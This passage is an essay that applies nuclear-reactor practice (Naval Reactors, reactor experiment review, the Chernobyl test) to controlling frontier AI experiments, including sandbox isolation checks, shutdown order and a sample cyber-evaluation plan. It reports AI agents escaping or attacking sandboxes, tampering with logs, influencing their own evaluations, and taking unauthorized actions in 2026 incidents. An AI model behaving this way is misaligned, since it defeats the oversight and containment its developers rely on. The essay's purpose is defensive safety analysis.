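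The department also wants its staff to believe that there is "no such thing as a 'routine' task". This makes sense as advice about attitude, though as a description it is hard to reconcile with the department's own account of skill-based work. People who do a job every day become comfortable with its risks, and the department thinks overconfidence is particularly evident after seven to nine years. A lab can classify a task as routine when deciding how to control it and still want the person doing it to stay a little nervous.

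### Confirming that a sandbox has no route to the internet

Suppose an engineer has to confirm that the sandbox has no route to the internet before a capability evaluation. Her team can write the steps in advance. From inside the sandbox, she tries to reach several outside machines, by name and by numerical address, over each type of connection the software can make. She tries to look up a domain name, because lookups can carry data out even where a firewall stops ordinary web traffic. She compares the firewall's settings with the approved copy. Then she reads the log of an outside machine her team set up to record anything arriving from the sandbox.

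Every attempt should fail, and the log should stay empty. A connection can also fail because the outside machine is switched off, so a good procedure would have her first confirm that she can reach it from an ordinary computer. She sees any mismatch within minutes. The agent hasn't started yet, so the sandbox can stay empty until someone finds the leak. If the lab runs the check before every evaluation, staff will soon find many of the faults in the procedure. The task meets all five conditions about as well as setting up valves on a submarine does.

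However, it meets them only for the routes on the list. Failed attempts can't prove that no other route exists, and an agent might find one the engineers never thought of, perhaps through a service they deliberately let the sandbox reach, such as a software package repository. Searching for unlisted routes is knowledge-based work, because nobody knows the steps beforehand or can say for certain when the search is finished. An engineer who closes twelve known routes and signs a form saying "no route to the internet" has followed the procedure exactly, but has shown only that those twelve routes are closed.

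The check also covers only the moment when she makes it. If a colleague changes a firewall setting an hour later, the form is out of date, so the team would have to repeat the check or monitor the connections throughout the evaluation. Stopping is more complicated once the agent is running. Halting the agent should be enough if the sandbox has contained it, but if it has already started a program on somebody else's computer, that program may keep running.

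### Finding the cause of a jump in training error

During a training run, the model's error may jump when it should be falling. The cause could be a damaged batch of data, a setting that makes each adjustment to the model too large, a chip that returns wrong numbers, a mistake in new code, or several of these together. Finding the cause involves some troubleshooting and some root cause analysis, both of which the Department of Energy gives as examples of knowledge-based work.

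The engineers can't list the correct steps in advance, because each test depends on the result of the previous one. They might run the same data again on different chips. If the error jumps again, they will suspect the data or the code, and if it doesn't, they will look at the chips. They can say what result to expect from a test under each possible cause, but not which result they'll get. A wrong diagnosis may also look right for a while, because this kind of error sometimes falls on its own, and whoever changed a setting just beforehand will be inclined to think the change fixed it.

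The engineers can easily pause the run because they have a checkpoint, and the only harm is the cost of idle chips, although on a large run that cost will put them under some pressure to hurry. Jumps in error may recur often enough for the engineers to refine a procedure, but if each jump has a different cause, correcting the procedure after one won't help much with the next.

Parts of the job do meet the conditions. The engineers can have an exact procedure for the first few minutes: pause the run, keep the last good checkpoint, save the logs and tell the person responsible. They can have another for resuming the run, for example by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the data that the model was processing when the error jumped. This may work without showing them what caused the jump.

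Some of the diagnosis can also become routine. Once the engineers have traced several jumps to the same chip fault, they can write a test for it and run it every time. They then have to watch for the tyre technician's mistake, since a later jump may look the same but have nothing to do with the chips.

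## How reactor programmes controlled experiments

Reactor engineers have also faced problems for which nobody could write out the correct steps. When Naval Reactors opened, no ship had ever run on nuclear power. Its engineers would later require sailors to follow procedures exactly, but they first had to work out what those procedures should be, and they did not run that work the way sailors operate a reactor at sea.

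### Research at Naval Reactors, 1949–1959

In June 1946 the navy sent a small team under Rickover to Oak Ridge, a laboratory of the wartime atomic bomb project, to learn what physicists knew about reactors. The physicists didn't know enough to design one for a ship. In *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, Bob Bovey, a former submarine commander, describes how each team member took a subject, questioned the laboratory's staff and wrote papers for the others to review. Bovey was struck by how elementary much of the early research was. For example, Naval Reactors was surprised by how little anyone knew about how water affects other materials.

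By 1959 about 120 scientists and engineers at headquarters oversaw some 2,000 in the laboratories. Bovey writes that if you ask one of these veterans what made the research work, the first answer will be "people". He attributes this to an emphasis on "individuals rather than processes". Rickover gave each staff member definite responsibilities and held that person accountable for every part of them.

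This account of the office that wrote the manuals may be less surprising than it sounds, because Bovey's subject is how headquarters managed research. A technician handling a radioactive sample may well have had an exact procedure to follow. The veterans were also remembering a success, and participants in a success tend to credit the individuals involved. But two historians with full access to the programme's files came to a similar view. Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962*, began by wondering whether Rickover had a "magic formula" that others could use, and found that he and his staff had been unable to define one. In the foreword, the chairman of their advisory committee highlights the critical role of individual personalities.

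Headquarters chose the questions and left the technique to the laboratory. It thought of a laboratory as a violinist in an orchestra, whose conductor decides what to play but not how the violinist plays it. But according to Bovey, Rickover was ruthless in ending research that did not contribute to a specific project, and his staff judged results often, in debates that were sometimes bruising. If they thought a laboratory employee lacked ability or dedication, they demanded a replacement.

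Naval Reactors tried to be a "demanding customer". According to a description Bovey quotes, such a customer sets technical requirements detailed enough to get a working product but not so detailed that the contractor stops thinking, and adjusts them when the work runs into difficulty. Contractors are supposed to question suggestions from headquarters that they think are bad. A sailor can also question a step, but the navy has already decided how he should do the job, whereas a laboratory had to work that out.

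Naval Reactors also worked in parallel on reactors cooled by pressurised water, liquid sodium and gas. Its engineers gave up on gas for ships in 1949, sent one sodium-cooled submarine to sea, and settled on water. They also explored alternatives for smaller choices, such as the material for control rods, the neutron-absorbing rods that operators move in and out of a reactor to control its power. Parallel work costs more, but it lets the programme survive a wrong guess. Within headquarters, each technical director controlled the money for his own field. Separate project officers acted as critics, telling him when his people were "polishing the cannon ball" and should move on.

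### Zirconium

The uranium in a water-cooled reactor needs a metal covering, or cladding, that is strong, resists hot water and absorbs few neutrons, since every neutron it absorbs is lost to the chain reaction. In the late 1940s an Oak Ridge engineer suggested zirconium, but nobody had ever produced it in quantity, and in tests it seemed to absorb far too many neutrons.

Late in 1947 Herbert Pomerance, an Oak Ridge physicist, found that most of zirconium's neutron absorption came from an impurity, hafnium. Purified zirconium would be nearly transparent to neutrons. But nobody knew whether removing the hafnium would weaken the metal or make it corrode.

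Rickover committed the programme to zirconium on this evidence. Engineers began testing the pure metal and looking for better alloys, while others worked out how to mass-produce it and make fuel elements from it. American production in 1948 was about 86 pounds, at $135 to $235 a pound. Two of the laboratories did not conclude until March 1950 that they could assemble the fuel plate they wanted. By 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission was signing contracts for 2.2 million pounds a year at $4.80 to $8 a pound. Hafnium, which had to be removed from the zirconium, absorbed neutrons so well that engineers developed it for control rods.

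Engineers had already chosen a zirconium alloy called zircaloy to clad the fuel at Shippingport, the civilian power station that Naval Reactors designed in Pennsylvania, when tests unexpectedly showed that it absorbed hydrogen from hot water. Hydrogen can make zirconium brittle, and at first nobody understood how it behaved inside the metal. The engineers tested samples inside and outside a reactor and measured how the hydrogen moved when one part of the metal was hotter or under more stress than another, which allowed them to predict where it would go. Further research showed that the nickel in zircaloy sped up the absorption, which pointed to alloys without the problem.

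The researchers could follow exact steps for heating a sample or measuring its hydrogen, but nobody could have written a procedure for the whole investigation, because the next test depended on a result that no one had expected. That result came from expendable metal samples and was the most useful thing the tests produced, whereas an unexpected reading during a reactor watch means that something has gone wrong.

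### Land-based prototypes

Samples can't show how a whole plant will behave, so Naval Reactors engineers tested sudden changes in power on land prototypes before ships encountered them at sea. If a prototype reactor in the Idaho desert shut itself down, the engineers could find out why on site.

The first prototype and the submarine Nautilus were built at nearly the same time, according to the foreword to Duncan's history. The prototype first sustained a chain reaction in the spring of 1953, and Nautilus left for its first sea trials in January 1955, so the engineers had less than two years to learn from the prototype before the submarine sailed. Building both together saved time, but a fault discovered in the prototype in Idaho might already have been built into the submarine in Connecticut.

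Rickover told Congress that he had several times stopped work to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay. He thought people had to guard against hoping that things would work out, especially when they had spent a lot of time on a project and felt it was theirs. This was something like a duty for engineers to stop work, although it depended on a strong-willed director.

The sodium-cooled reactor shows the limits of the method. It too had a full-scale land prototype before it went to sea in the submarine Seawolf in 1957. Two years later the navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor, after the sodium caused what Bovey calls debilitating maintenance problems. He doesn't explain whether the prototype had failed to reveal these problems or the navy had gone ahead despite them.

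### Approving an experiment at a research reactor

Few experimenters can build a second reactor if they damage the first, so civilian reactor staff usually rely on an approved experiment plan, which sets the experiment's purpose, its limits, the conditions for stopping it and the person responsible. The plan leaves the result and some of the steps open.

Research reactors have used such plans for decades. These are mostly small reactors, many at universities, that supply neutrons for experiments. A user might put a rock sample beside the reactor's core and measure what the neutrons do to it. The sample can also affect the reactor. If it absorbs neutrons, it holds back the chain reaction, and the power will rise if the sample falls out of place.

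*Review of Experiments for Research Reactors* (1976), by staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorsed an industry standard for reviewing experiments, with some changes. Reviewers had to confirm that an experiment stayed within the limits in the reactor's licence, raised no unreviewed safety question, and did not endanger people or equipment. Riskier experiments needed more senior approval. Members of the reactor's safety committee could advise on experiments in which they were directly involved but could not take part in the decision.

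The most instructive part of the guide concerns reactivity, which measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. If each fission leads on average to *k* further fissions, the reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. At zero the power stays level, and above zero it rises. Reviewers worked out the most reactivity that an experiment could add, and the limit depended on how firmly the experimenter had fixed it in place:

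- For an experiment secured to the reactor, reviewers supposed that something went wrong anyway and all of its reactivity arrived at once. The resulting surge must not be likely to expose anyone to more radiation than federal rules allowed.
- For an unsecured experiment, which could more easily shift by accident, the limit was stricter. The same sudden step must not break a safety limit or use up the margin that operators needed to shut the reactor down.
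- If the experimenter meant to move something during the experiment, the reactor's controls had to be able to compensate as fast as it moved.

For all of this, the reviewers only need to know the worst the experiment could do to the reactor, which is often much easier to work out than what the experiment will find.

The NRC's staff wanted detailed procedures in addition to the plan, so an experimenter worked under both. He chose the question and the sample, and interpreted the result. An exact procedure governed loading and removing the sample. One procedure could cover any number of identical experiments, but it was supposed to expire after a set time so that someone would have to review it.

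The NRC withdrew this guide in 2013 because it no longer provided useful information. Research reactors still separate new work from repeated work. TRTR's *Regulatory Guidance*, a list of current documents from the association of American research reactors, includes ANSI/ANS-15.1, a standard for the limits and management rules in a research reactor's licence. Under that standard, a review committee considers every new experiment or class of experiment, and a manager approves it in writing. Substantial changes to an approved experiment go back to the committee, but somebody more junior can approve minor ones. A university that irradiates rocks every week doesn't need a committee review for each rock, but it would need one to irradiate an explosive for the first time.

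### Critical experiments

In a critical experiment, people arrange nuclear fuel in a new way to find the point where the chain reaction just sustains itself (*k* = 1). They can't know beforehand exactly how much fuel this will take. If they overshoot by much, the power can rise faster than anyone can react.

So they approach the point in steps, with a neutron source in the assembly and detectors beside it. As *k* rises, the fuel multiplies the source's neutrons by roughly 1/(1 − *k*), and the detectors count more of them. The inverse of this multiplication falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1. The experimenters plot the inverse against the amount of fuel and extend a line through the latest points to zero, which gives their prediction of the critical amount.

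Suppose that 20 fuel rods double the count. The inverse has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so a straight line reaches zero at 40 rods. A common rule of thumb is to add no more than half of what remains, which allows ten more. With 30 rods, the experimenters expect the count to be four times the original. If it is eight times, the inverse is 0.125, and a line through the last two points reaches zero at about 33 rods, so they are about three rods from critical instead of the ten they expected. The rule of thumb now allows one more rod, but they would be unwise to add any until they know why the prediction was so far out.

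The American standard for this work, ANSI/ANS-1, requires that caution. During a first approach, nobody may add more reactivity until the experimenters have observed and understood the effect of the last addition. Management must make clear who is responsible for safety, and everyone taking part must review the plan beforehand. If anybody doubts that a step is safe, the experiment must stop until someone has resolved the doubt.

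A critical experiment therefore has something very like the sailor's expected reading, even though nobody has done the experiment before. The plan can't give the number of rods for the fourth step, but it can fix how the experimenters will choose that number, what they must measure before going on and what will make them stop. At each step they make a fresh prediction and compare it with the count to check whether they still understand what they are doing. The method works because the count changes smoothly and gives warning. It would be much less useful in an experiment where a long period without change ends in a sudden, large one.

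### Tests at a power plant

A power plant's staff sometimes need to run tests as well. In the United States, they use a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, to decide whether they must ask the NRC first. Each plant has a safety analysis report, in which the owner identifies what could go wrong and shows that the plant could cope. When the NRC issued its 1976 guide, a plant could run a test not described in this report without asking the NRC, unless the test required a change to the limits in the licence or involved an "unreviewed safety question".

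The NRC later rewrote the regulation completely, and its *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explained the new criteria to inspectors. A plant needs prior approval for a test that meets any of the eight criteria. Four cover tests that would make an accident or an equipment failure more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse. Another covers tests that could lead to a type of accident the safety analysis doesn't include. The regulation applies to procedures as well as equipment, so altering a procedure can count as a change to the plant under the current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

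The plant's own staff make this judgement and must keep a written record of it. This is practical because the NRC could hardly approve every small test at every plant. But the staff compare the test with their existing safety analysis, so if that analysis omits a hazard, they may answer every question honestly and still misjudge the test.

### The Chernobyl test of 26 April 1986

The test that destroyed Unit 4 at Chernobyl had a sensible purpose. If the plant lost electricity, the pumps that pushed water through the reactor would slow down. A heavy turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the pumps during that time.

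The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It updates the group's first report, from 1986, and includes the findings of a Soviet commission. According to the commission, engineers should have done the turbine test before Unit 4 opened in 1983. The plant had tried it on Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine could not supply adequate current for long enough. Engineers repeated the test with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, so by 1986 it probably seemed familiar.

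Perhaps for that reason, the test programme got a weak safety review. People at the plant treated it as a purely electrical test. The commission disagreed, because the programme changed the power supply to essential equipment and required staff to interfere with protection systems. In its view, the reactor's designers, its scientific manager and the regulator should all have approved the programme, but the regulations of the time did not require the plant to ask any of them. The commission also found the programme's safety measures unsatisfactory by later standards. It saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test itself, and instead blamed the programme writers' lack of knowledge about how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

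The programme called for the reactor to produce 700 megawatts of heat, a little over a fifth of full power. (Nuclear Engineering International puts the planned level at about 30 per cent.) The staff ran the test at 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent.

They had several reasons to stop before then. Some involve the reactivity margin, which measures how much control the operators had left, expressed as a number of control rods still in the core. The times are from the commission's chronology.

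| Time | What happened | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 07:10 | The calculated margin was 13.2 rods | The operating procedures required immediate shutdown at 15 |
| 25 April, 14:00 | Staff disconnected the emergency cooling for the test, and the electricity grid's controller asked them to postpone it | They no longer had a reason to run without emergency cooling |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power fell to about 30 megawatts as an engineer changed from one control system to another | The programme did not allow for this |
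| 26 April, about 01:00 | Staff got the power back up to only 200 megawatts | The programme specified 700 |

The staff had some excuse on the first morning, because the computer program that calculated the margin was leaving out 12 rods. An engineer noted in the log that it was unreliable, but the staff had no instructions for that situation. Under a duty to stop when a limit is passed, staff should also stop when they can't tell whether it has been passed. The commission did not think this violation caused the accident. INSAG did not think the missing emergency cooling caused it either, but said that running without it for about 11 hours suggested nobody took the protection systems very seriously.

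The drop in power just after midnight mattered much more. When a reactor's power falls, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and reduces the power further. To raise the power again, the staff pulled out more and more control rods. By the start of the test the margin was down to 8 rods, but the staff didn't know this because engineers calculated it only after the accident. INSAG says the operating staff "did not stop and think" at this stage. They changed the test to suit the reactor's condition. In INSAG's view, when a test procedure doesn't work, the test should stop while people assess any change through a process planned in advance.

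At 01:23:04 the staff shut off steam to the turbine and the test began. The readings stayed within the expected range for about half a minute. At 01:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the commission could not establish why.

The button sent the control rods into the core, and this probably destroyed the reactor. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reactivity there rose. A full insertion took 18 seconds. Within three seconds of the button being pressed, the power had passed 530 megawatts, and six seconds later an alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. As the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, which drove the power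 higher.

INSAG was not certain what started the surge, and some of the physics is still disputed. A reply in Nuclear Engineering International rejects the theory that the high flow made the water boil at the bottom of the core and become unstable. But the shutdown system could certainly have started the surge, as most analysts think it did.

The duty to stop was much less simple than INSAG's criticism suggests. The commission believed that from about 00:30 using the emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, an operator who refused to continue at one o'clock and pressed the shutdown button would have caused the disaster 20 minutes early. The staff should have stopped at 00:28, when the power collapsed and before they pulled out the extra rods. After that, they needed a way to shut the reactor down slowly, but they hadn't been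 given one.

### Who was to blame

In 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident through an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations. INSAG, the agency's safety advisory group, found this plausible and largely repeated it. Six years later it withdrew several of the charges. It had reported that the rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts. No such rule had existed, though INSAG thought one should have. The test programme included disconnecting the emergency cooling, and the plant's chief engineer had authorised it. No document forbade running all eight main pumps together. The staff had blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as the procedures required at such low power.

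Some of the procedures contradicted each other, so an operator following them exactly could have found both permission to continue and a prohibition. After the power collapsed, one section allowed staff to raise it again as long as it had not fallen below the lowest level they could control. Another section, on restarting after a short shutdown, required a margin of at least 30 rods, and the last figure before the collapse was 26. The procedures did not specify which instrument determined whether the reactor had shut down. The neutron recorder read zero for about five minutes, but the heat output never quite reached zero.

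The operators also did not know that the margin determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. The procedures treated it only as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core. The instruments for calculating it were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Staff at another plant had discovered the rods' dangerous effect in 1983. The chief design engineer's organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the operating procedures never included that limit.

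If the regulations had required the chief design engineer to approve the test programme, it would have gone to the one office that certainly knew about the rods, and he might have connected them with the test. But he had not corrected the design as he had promised, and people generally seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. INSAG, however, thinks that independent review would surely have exposed the design faults.

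The commission went further than INSAG in clearing the operators. It pointed out that the plant could have reached much the same condition without the test. If an automatic system had cut the reactor from full power to 200 or 300 megawatts, the margin could have fallen below 15 rods within about an hour, and any attempt to shut down might then have had the same result. INSAG shifted the emphasis towards the design and the weak regulator, but it didn't accept that this excused anyone, and it still called the unapproved changes to the test the most reprehensible thing the staff did. Both judgements seem fair, because the staff knew enough at 00:28 that they should have stopped, but they couldn't have known what the shutdown button would do an hour later.

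The commission's report quotes the Soviet scientists who had been responsible for the reactor, and their account is its strongest challenge to relying on exact compliance. They traced the accident partly to the belief that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety, which people had drawn from the supposedly accident-free record of Soviet military reactors. (In fact, a reactor failure aboard the submarine K-19 had killed several of its crew in 1961.) The scientists concluded that safety "cannot be based on instructions", and that a reactor should shut itself down when it passes a limit, without waiting for an operator.

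Engineers made changes of this kind to the other reactors of that type. They sped up the emergency shutdown, put a display of the margin in the control room and altered the fuel so that boiling would add less reactivity. Bypassing the protection system now requires two keys.

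## Whether exact compliance can govern an experiment

Reactor engineers ran experiments under plans that fixed the limits and left the result open. Someone could accept all of that and still think the naval rule has no place in AI research. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Exact compliance requires someone to write and approve the steps before anyone takes them.
2. Nobody can know all the steps of a novel experiment in advance.
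3. Frontier AI research consists largely of novel experiments.
4. Therefore, exact compliance cannot govern frontier AI research.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Even if the research is largely novel, the rule might still govern the rest, and a team that doesn't know all 40 steps of an experiment may know 35 of them. But the general doubt is reasonable, and scholars have had a similar dispute about NASA. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigating board judged NASA against the standard of high reliability organisations. Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, replied that the board had misapplied the research on such organisations, and that NASA's human spaceflight programmes had never been one, "nor could it be". Their conclusion is about a whole organisation rather than written steps, so it does not settle whether exact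 compliance can govern a particular task.

### Writing the steps in advance

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, although "before" can mean a few minutes before. In a critical experiment, the plan specifies how people will choose the next step, and they choose it when they reach it. The American maintenance crews that Bourrier studied could get a changed step approved while they waited.

Clinical trials are a counterexample to premise 2. Researchers run a trial because nobody knows whether the new drug works, yet the protocol fixes who may take part, what dose they get and when doctors examine them. Slides from Boston University (2026) quote the international rules of good clinical practice, under which an investigator may deviate from the protocol only to remove an immediate hazard to participants, and must then tell the sponsor promptly. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Additional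 Requirements for Clinical Trials (ICH-GCP)* adds a duty to document every deviation. Together, these rules require something very close to exact compliance, with an exception for emergencies.

The people who write these protocols often have to change them, though. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing protocols, researchers modify the protocol after ethics approval in 34 to 59 per cent of trials. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* cites two studies of multinational commercial trials, in which 57 and 58.8 per cent of the trials had at least one amendment. The most common reason was new safety information, which is what amendments should be for. But the same studies suggest that sponsors could have avoided between a third and 45 per cent of the amendments.

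A trial can work like this partly because other researchers have already done the exploratory work, and the staff then repeat the same steps for many patients. Exploratory laboratory work is harder to write down. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a team's attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 published papers. None of the papers described an experiment well enough for the team to write a complete protocol without asking the original researchers. The team published peer-reviewed protocols for 87 experiments. Once laboratory work started, 67 per cent of the reviewed protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41 per cent of those changes. It completed 50 experiments.

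These experiments weren't even new. But the team worked from other people's incomplete descriptions, and a laboratory that writes down its own methods should do better. Premise 2 seems right about exploratory work, where anyone who writes a long procedure should expect to get something wrong. It is much less convincing about experiments that resemble a trial, as many capability evaluations do, since staff put one model after another through the same tasks.

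### Familiar handling and capable agents

Even when an AI experiment addresses a new question or uses a new model, staff can handle the model just as they handled the last one. This includes deciding who may use the model and with which tools, isolating it from other systems, logging what it does and shutting it down.

Other scientists seem to work this way too. Foresight Institute quotes an article about the researcher Dunbar, who sat in on laboratory meetings and read scientists' notebooks. He found that they mostly used established techniques, yet more than half of their data was unexpected. The account is second-hand, so the figure may be unreliable, but most people who have worked in a laboratory will have seen known steps produce surprising results.

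The reply is that a capable agent can make familiar handling unpredictable. A rock sample in a research reactor might fall out of its holder by accident, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers may attack its sandbox as it would any other computer. Engineers could follow the same isolation steps as last month and get the same readings, but the sandbox that held last month's model might not hold the new one.

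Staff may also let the model do some of the handling. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online essay from 2026, gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Staff short of time used the model to debug the software for evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developers', could influence its own measurements this way.

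This reply is strongest against isolation. It is weaker against access, because a person can withhold a password from the agent, and against shutdown, provided that the switch is somewhere the agent can't reach. Logging is in between, since an agent might tamper with a log on its own machine but would have more trouble altering one stored elsewhere. A lab can therefore keep its exact procedures for handling, but it should treat a more capable model as a change to the equipment and check again whether the old steps are enough, because a clean record with weaker models is poor evidence that they are.

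### Novel work and dangerous work

Premise 3 is about how much of the research is novel, not how much of it is dangerous. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 experiments a week and 800 of them are new in some important way. Most of the 800 might be small training runs that compare two settings, where the worst likely outcome is a useless model and a wasted evening of computing. Perhaps 20 of the 1,000 involve an agent with hacking tools or a live internet connection, and a few of those 20 might not be novel. With these invented numbers, premise 3 would be true, but the lab would need its strictest controls for only 2 per cent of its experiments.

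Labs already sort work by danger to some extent. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, but not all of its training. OpenAI requires its strictest security for work on cyber models and on Astra, a model family that it thinks may have a critical level of cyber capability. It kept much of the Astra work on hold until it could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

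A lab can also be wrong about where the danger is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. But the agents that attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation.

Even so, the argument against transferring exact compliance to research is now much weaker. It still holds for the researcher's own decisions, because no procedure can specify which experiment to try next or what a strange result means, but it doesn't show that the researcher should be free to improvise the firewall settings.

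### How often people would have to stop

The duty to stop might still make the work impossible, even with most of the steps known. Suppose that a procedure has *n* steps, and that each has the same chance *p* of a mismatch, meaning that staff can't carry out the step or get an unexpected result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all without a mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of having to stop at least once is therefore:

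1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a 40-step procedure. The figures in the last column are for a team that does 25 runs (1,000 steps) a week and continues after correcting each fault.

| Chance of a mismatch at each step | Runs that stop at least once | Average stops a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 4% | 1 |
| 1% | About 33% | 10 |
| 10% | About 98.5% | 100 |

The inputs are illustrative and don't come from any lab. It is also unrealistic to treat the steps as independent, because one wrong assumption will often spoil several at once, which concentrates the stops in fewer runs. The cancer biology project gives a very rough sense of scale. If each of its protocols had had 40 independent steps, a 67 per cent chance of needing a change would imply about a 2.7 per cent chance of a mismatch at each step.

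Suppose that one of the week's 1,000 steps reveals a real danger. At a mismatch rate of 0.1 per cent, it's the only stop of the week and everyone will look at it. At 10 per cent, it's one of a hundred, and the other 99 are things like a renamed file or a slow server. People who have interrupted their work 99 times for nothing will start clearing the small problems themselves, and will eventually clear a serious one by mistake.

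Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that operators at Three Mile Island had got into the habit of handling routine anomalies informally, because they couldn't treat each one as a potential crisis. By the time of the accident, practice at the plant differed widely from the written procedures.

If a rule stops people constantly, they will probably learn to ignore it, even when it matters. A lab can avoid this by requiring a stop only when something differs from a result that staff can predict. For example, staff can predict that the agent will contact only the machines on a list and that the log will keep arriving, even though they can't predict the model's score in an evaluation. Stops should then be fairly rare, even when the research often produces surprising results.

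### What stopping costs

Engineers can resume a paused training run from a checkpoint, so the main cost of a pause is leaving the chips idle. If a run used 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each (again, invented figures), a two-day stop would cost nearly $1 million. That is a lot to an engineer deciding alone at night whether a reading looks odd, but probably not to a company that can afford the run.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Axios reported that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September. So labs can survive long pauses even while competing. However, the companies made these decisions after serious incidents, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether a junior engineer could stop a run over a small mismatch.

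Going back to a checkpoint is harder when the fault is in what the model has learned. If a training environment has rewarded cheating for a week, the latest checkpoint includes the effects of that training. Engineers would have to work out when the fault began and find a checkpoint from before then.

Staff can restore a sandbox from a saved copy, but they may be unable to undo an agent's actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. If the agent has copied private data from a stranger's computer, or published a harmful software package that other people have installed, shutting it down won't reverse the harm. An agent that takes one action a second will take 600 if nobody reads the alert for ten minutes. Stopping it can also add to the damage, for example if it is halfway through rewriting somebody's database.

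For this reason the order of the shutdown matters. Software should cut the network connection first, since no person is quick enough, and then freeze the agent. Staff should save the agent's logs and memory and cancel every password it had. The shutdown suits an exact procedure because the steps are known and staff can practise them on a harmless program.

The procedure is less useful when people deliberately give the agent internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did this in a cyber test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a test like that, almost any action could be irreversible, so the lab has to rely on preventing the worst ones.

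### An experiment plan for a cyber evaluation

An experiment plan falls between a full procedure and the researcher's free judgement. The hypothetical plan below covers an evaluation of a new model's hacking ability, in which staff run the model as an agent with its safeguards off.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how many of 30 simulated company computers the model can break into without help. The team predicts between 5 and 15. |
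| Limits | The agents may contact only those 30 computers. One agent runs for the first hour, then five, then 50, for 12 hours in all. Staff must read the logs and account for what they find before each increase. No agent gets a password that works outside the sandbox. |
| Checks before the start | An engineer follows the approved procedure for confirming isolation, and a second engineer repeats it. They use the emergency switch to stop a harmless test program. They confirm that every task has a solution inside the sandbox. |
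| Stop conditions | An agent tries to contact any other computer. The log falls more than 60 seconds behind. An agent uses a password from outside the test. The person on watch can't explain what the agents are doing. Anyone taking part asks to stop. |
| Who may restart | The evaluation leader is responsible for the run and can stop it, but can't restart it. A named safety manager from another team can, after reading a written explanation. Any change to the limits needs a new approval. |

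Staff follow the checks, the shutdown procedure and the limits exactly, and nobody may change a limit partway through because the evaluation is going well. The plan does not fix the agents' steps or their score. If the model breaks into 25 computers, the result is surprising, but staff have no reason to stop unless they can't explain how it happened.

The rule about restarting prevents the person who most wants the result from deciding whether to restart. At Chernobyl, the staff changed their test to suit the reactor's condition. A plan like this would have required them to wait for someone else to decide.

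Some of the conditions may need revising. Agents often try to download software packages during ordinary tasks, so the ban on contacting other computers might stop the evaluation several times a day. The team could count only successful connections, but it would lose an early warning. Putting the usual packages in the sandbox would be better, because agents would have less reason to look elsewhere.

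A more basic weakness is that stop conditions cover only the problems somebody anticipated. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. It then added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted targets. The invented plan's check that every task has a solution may seem an obvious precaution only because something has already gone wrong.

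*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about engineering in general, that a system can easily be capable of more than people assume. Some conditions cover cases that their writers did not imagine. A list of 30 permitted computers excludes every other computer, as long as the monitoring can detect the contact. The condition about unexplained behaviour is broader still, though it depends on the judgement of someone who may be tired and reluctant to look foolish.

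A lab can also appoint a critic to look for missing conditions. Kroll and colleagues think critics need independence and real influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or when colleagues saw it as an exercise. They argue that being allowed to raise a concern does little good unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. This is a good reason to write stop conditions down, even if the list is incomplete.

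### Complying fully and still failing

Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can follow all its safety processes exactly and still produce a catastrophe. They rely on the concept of the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

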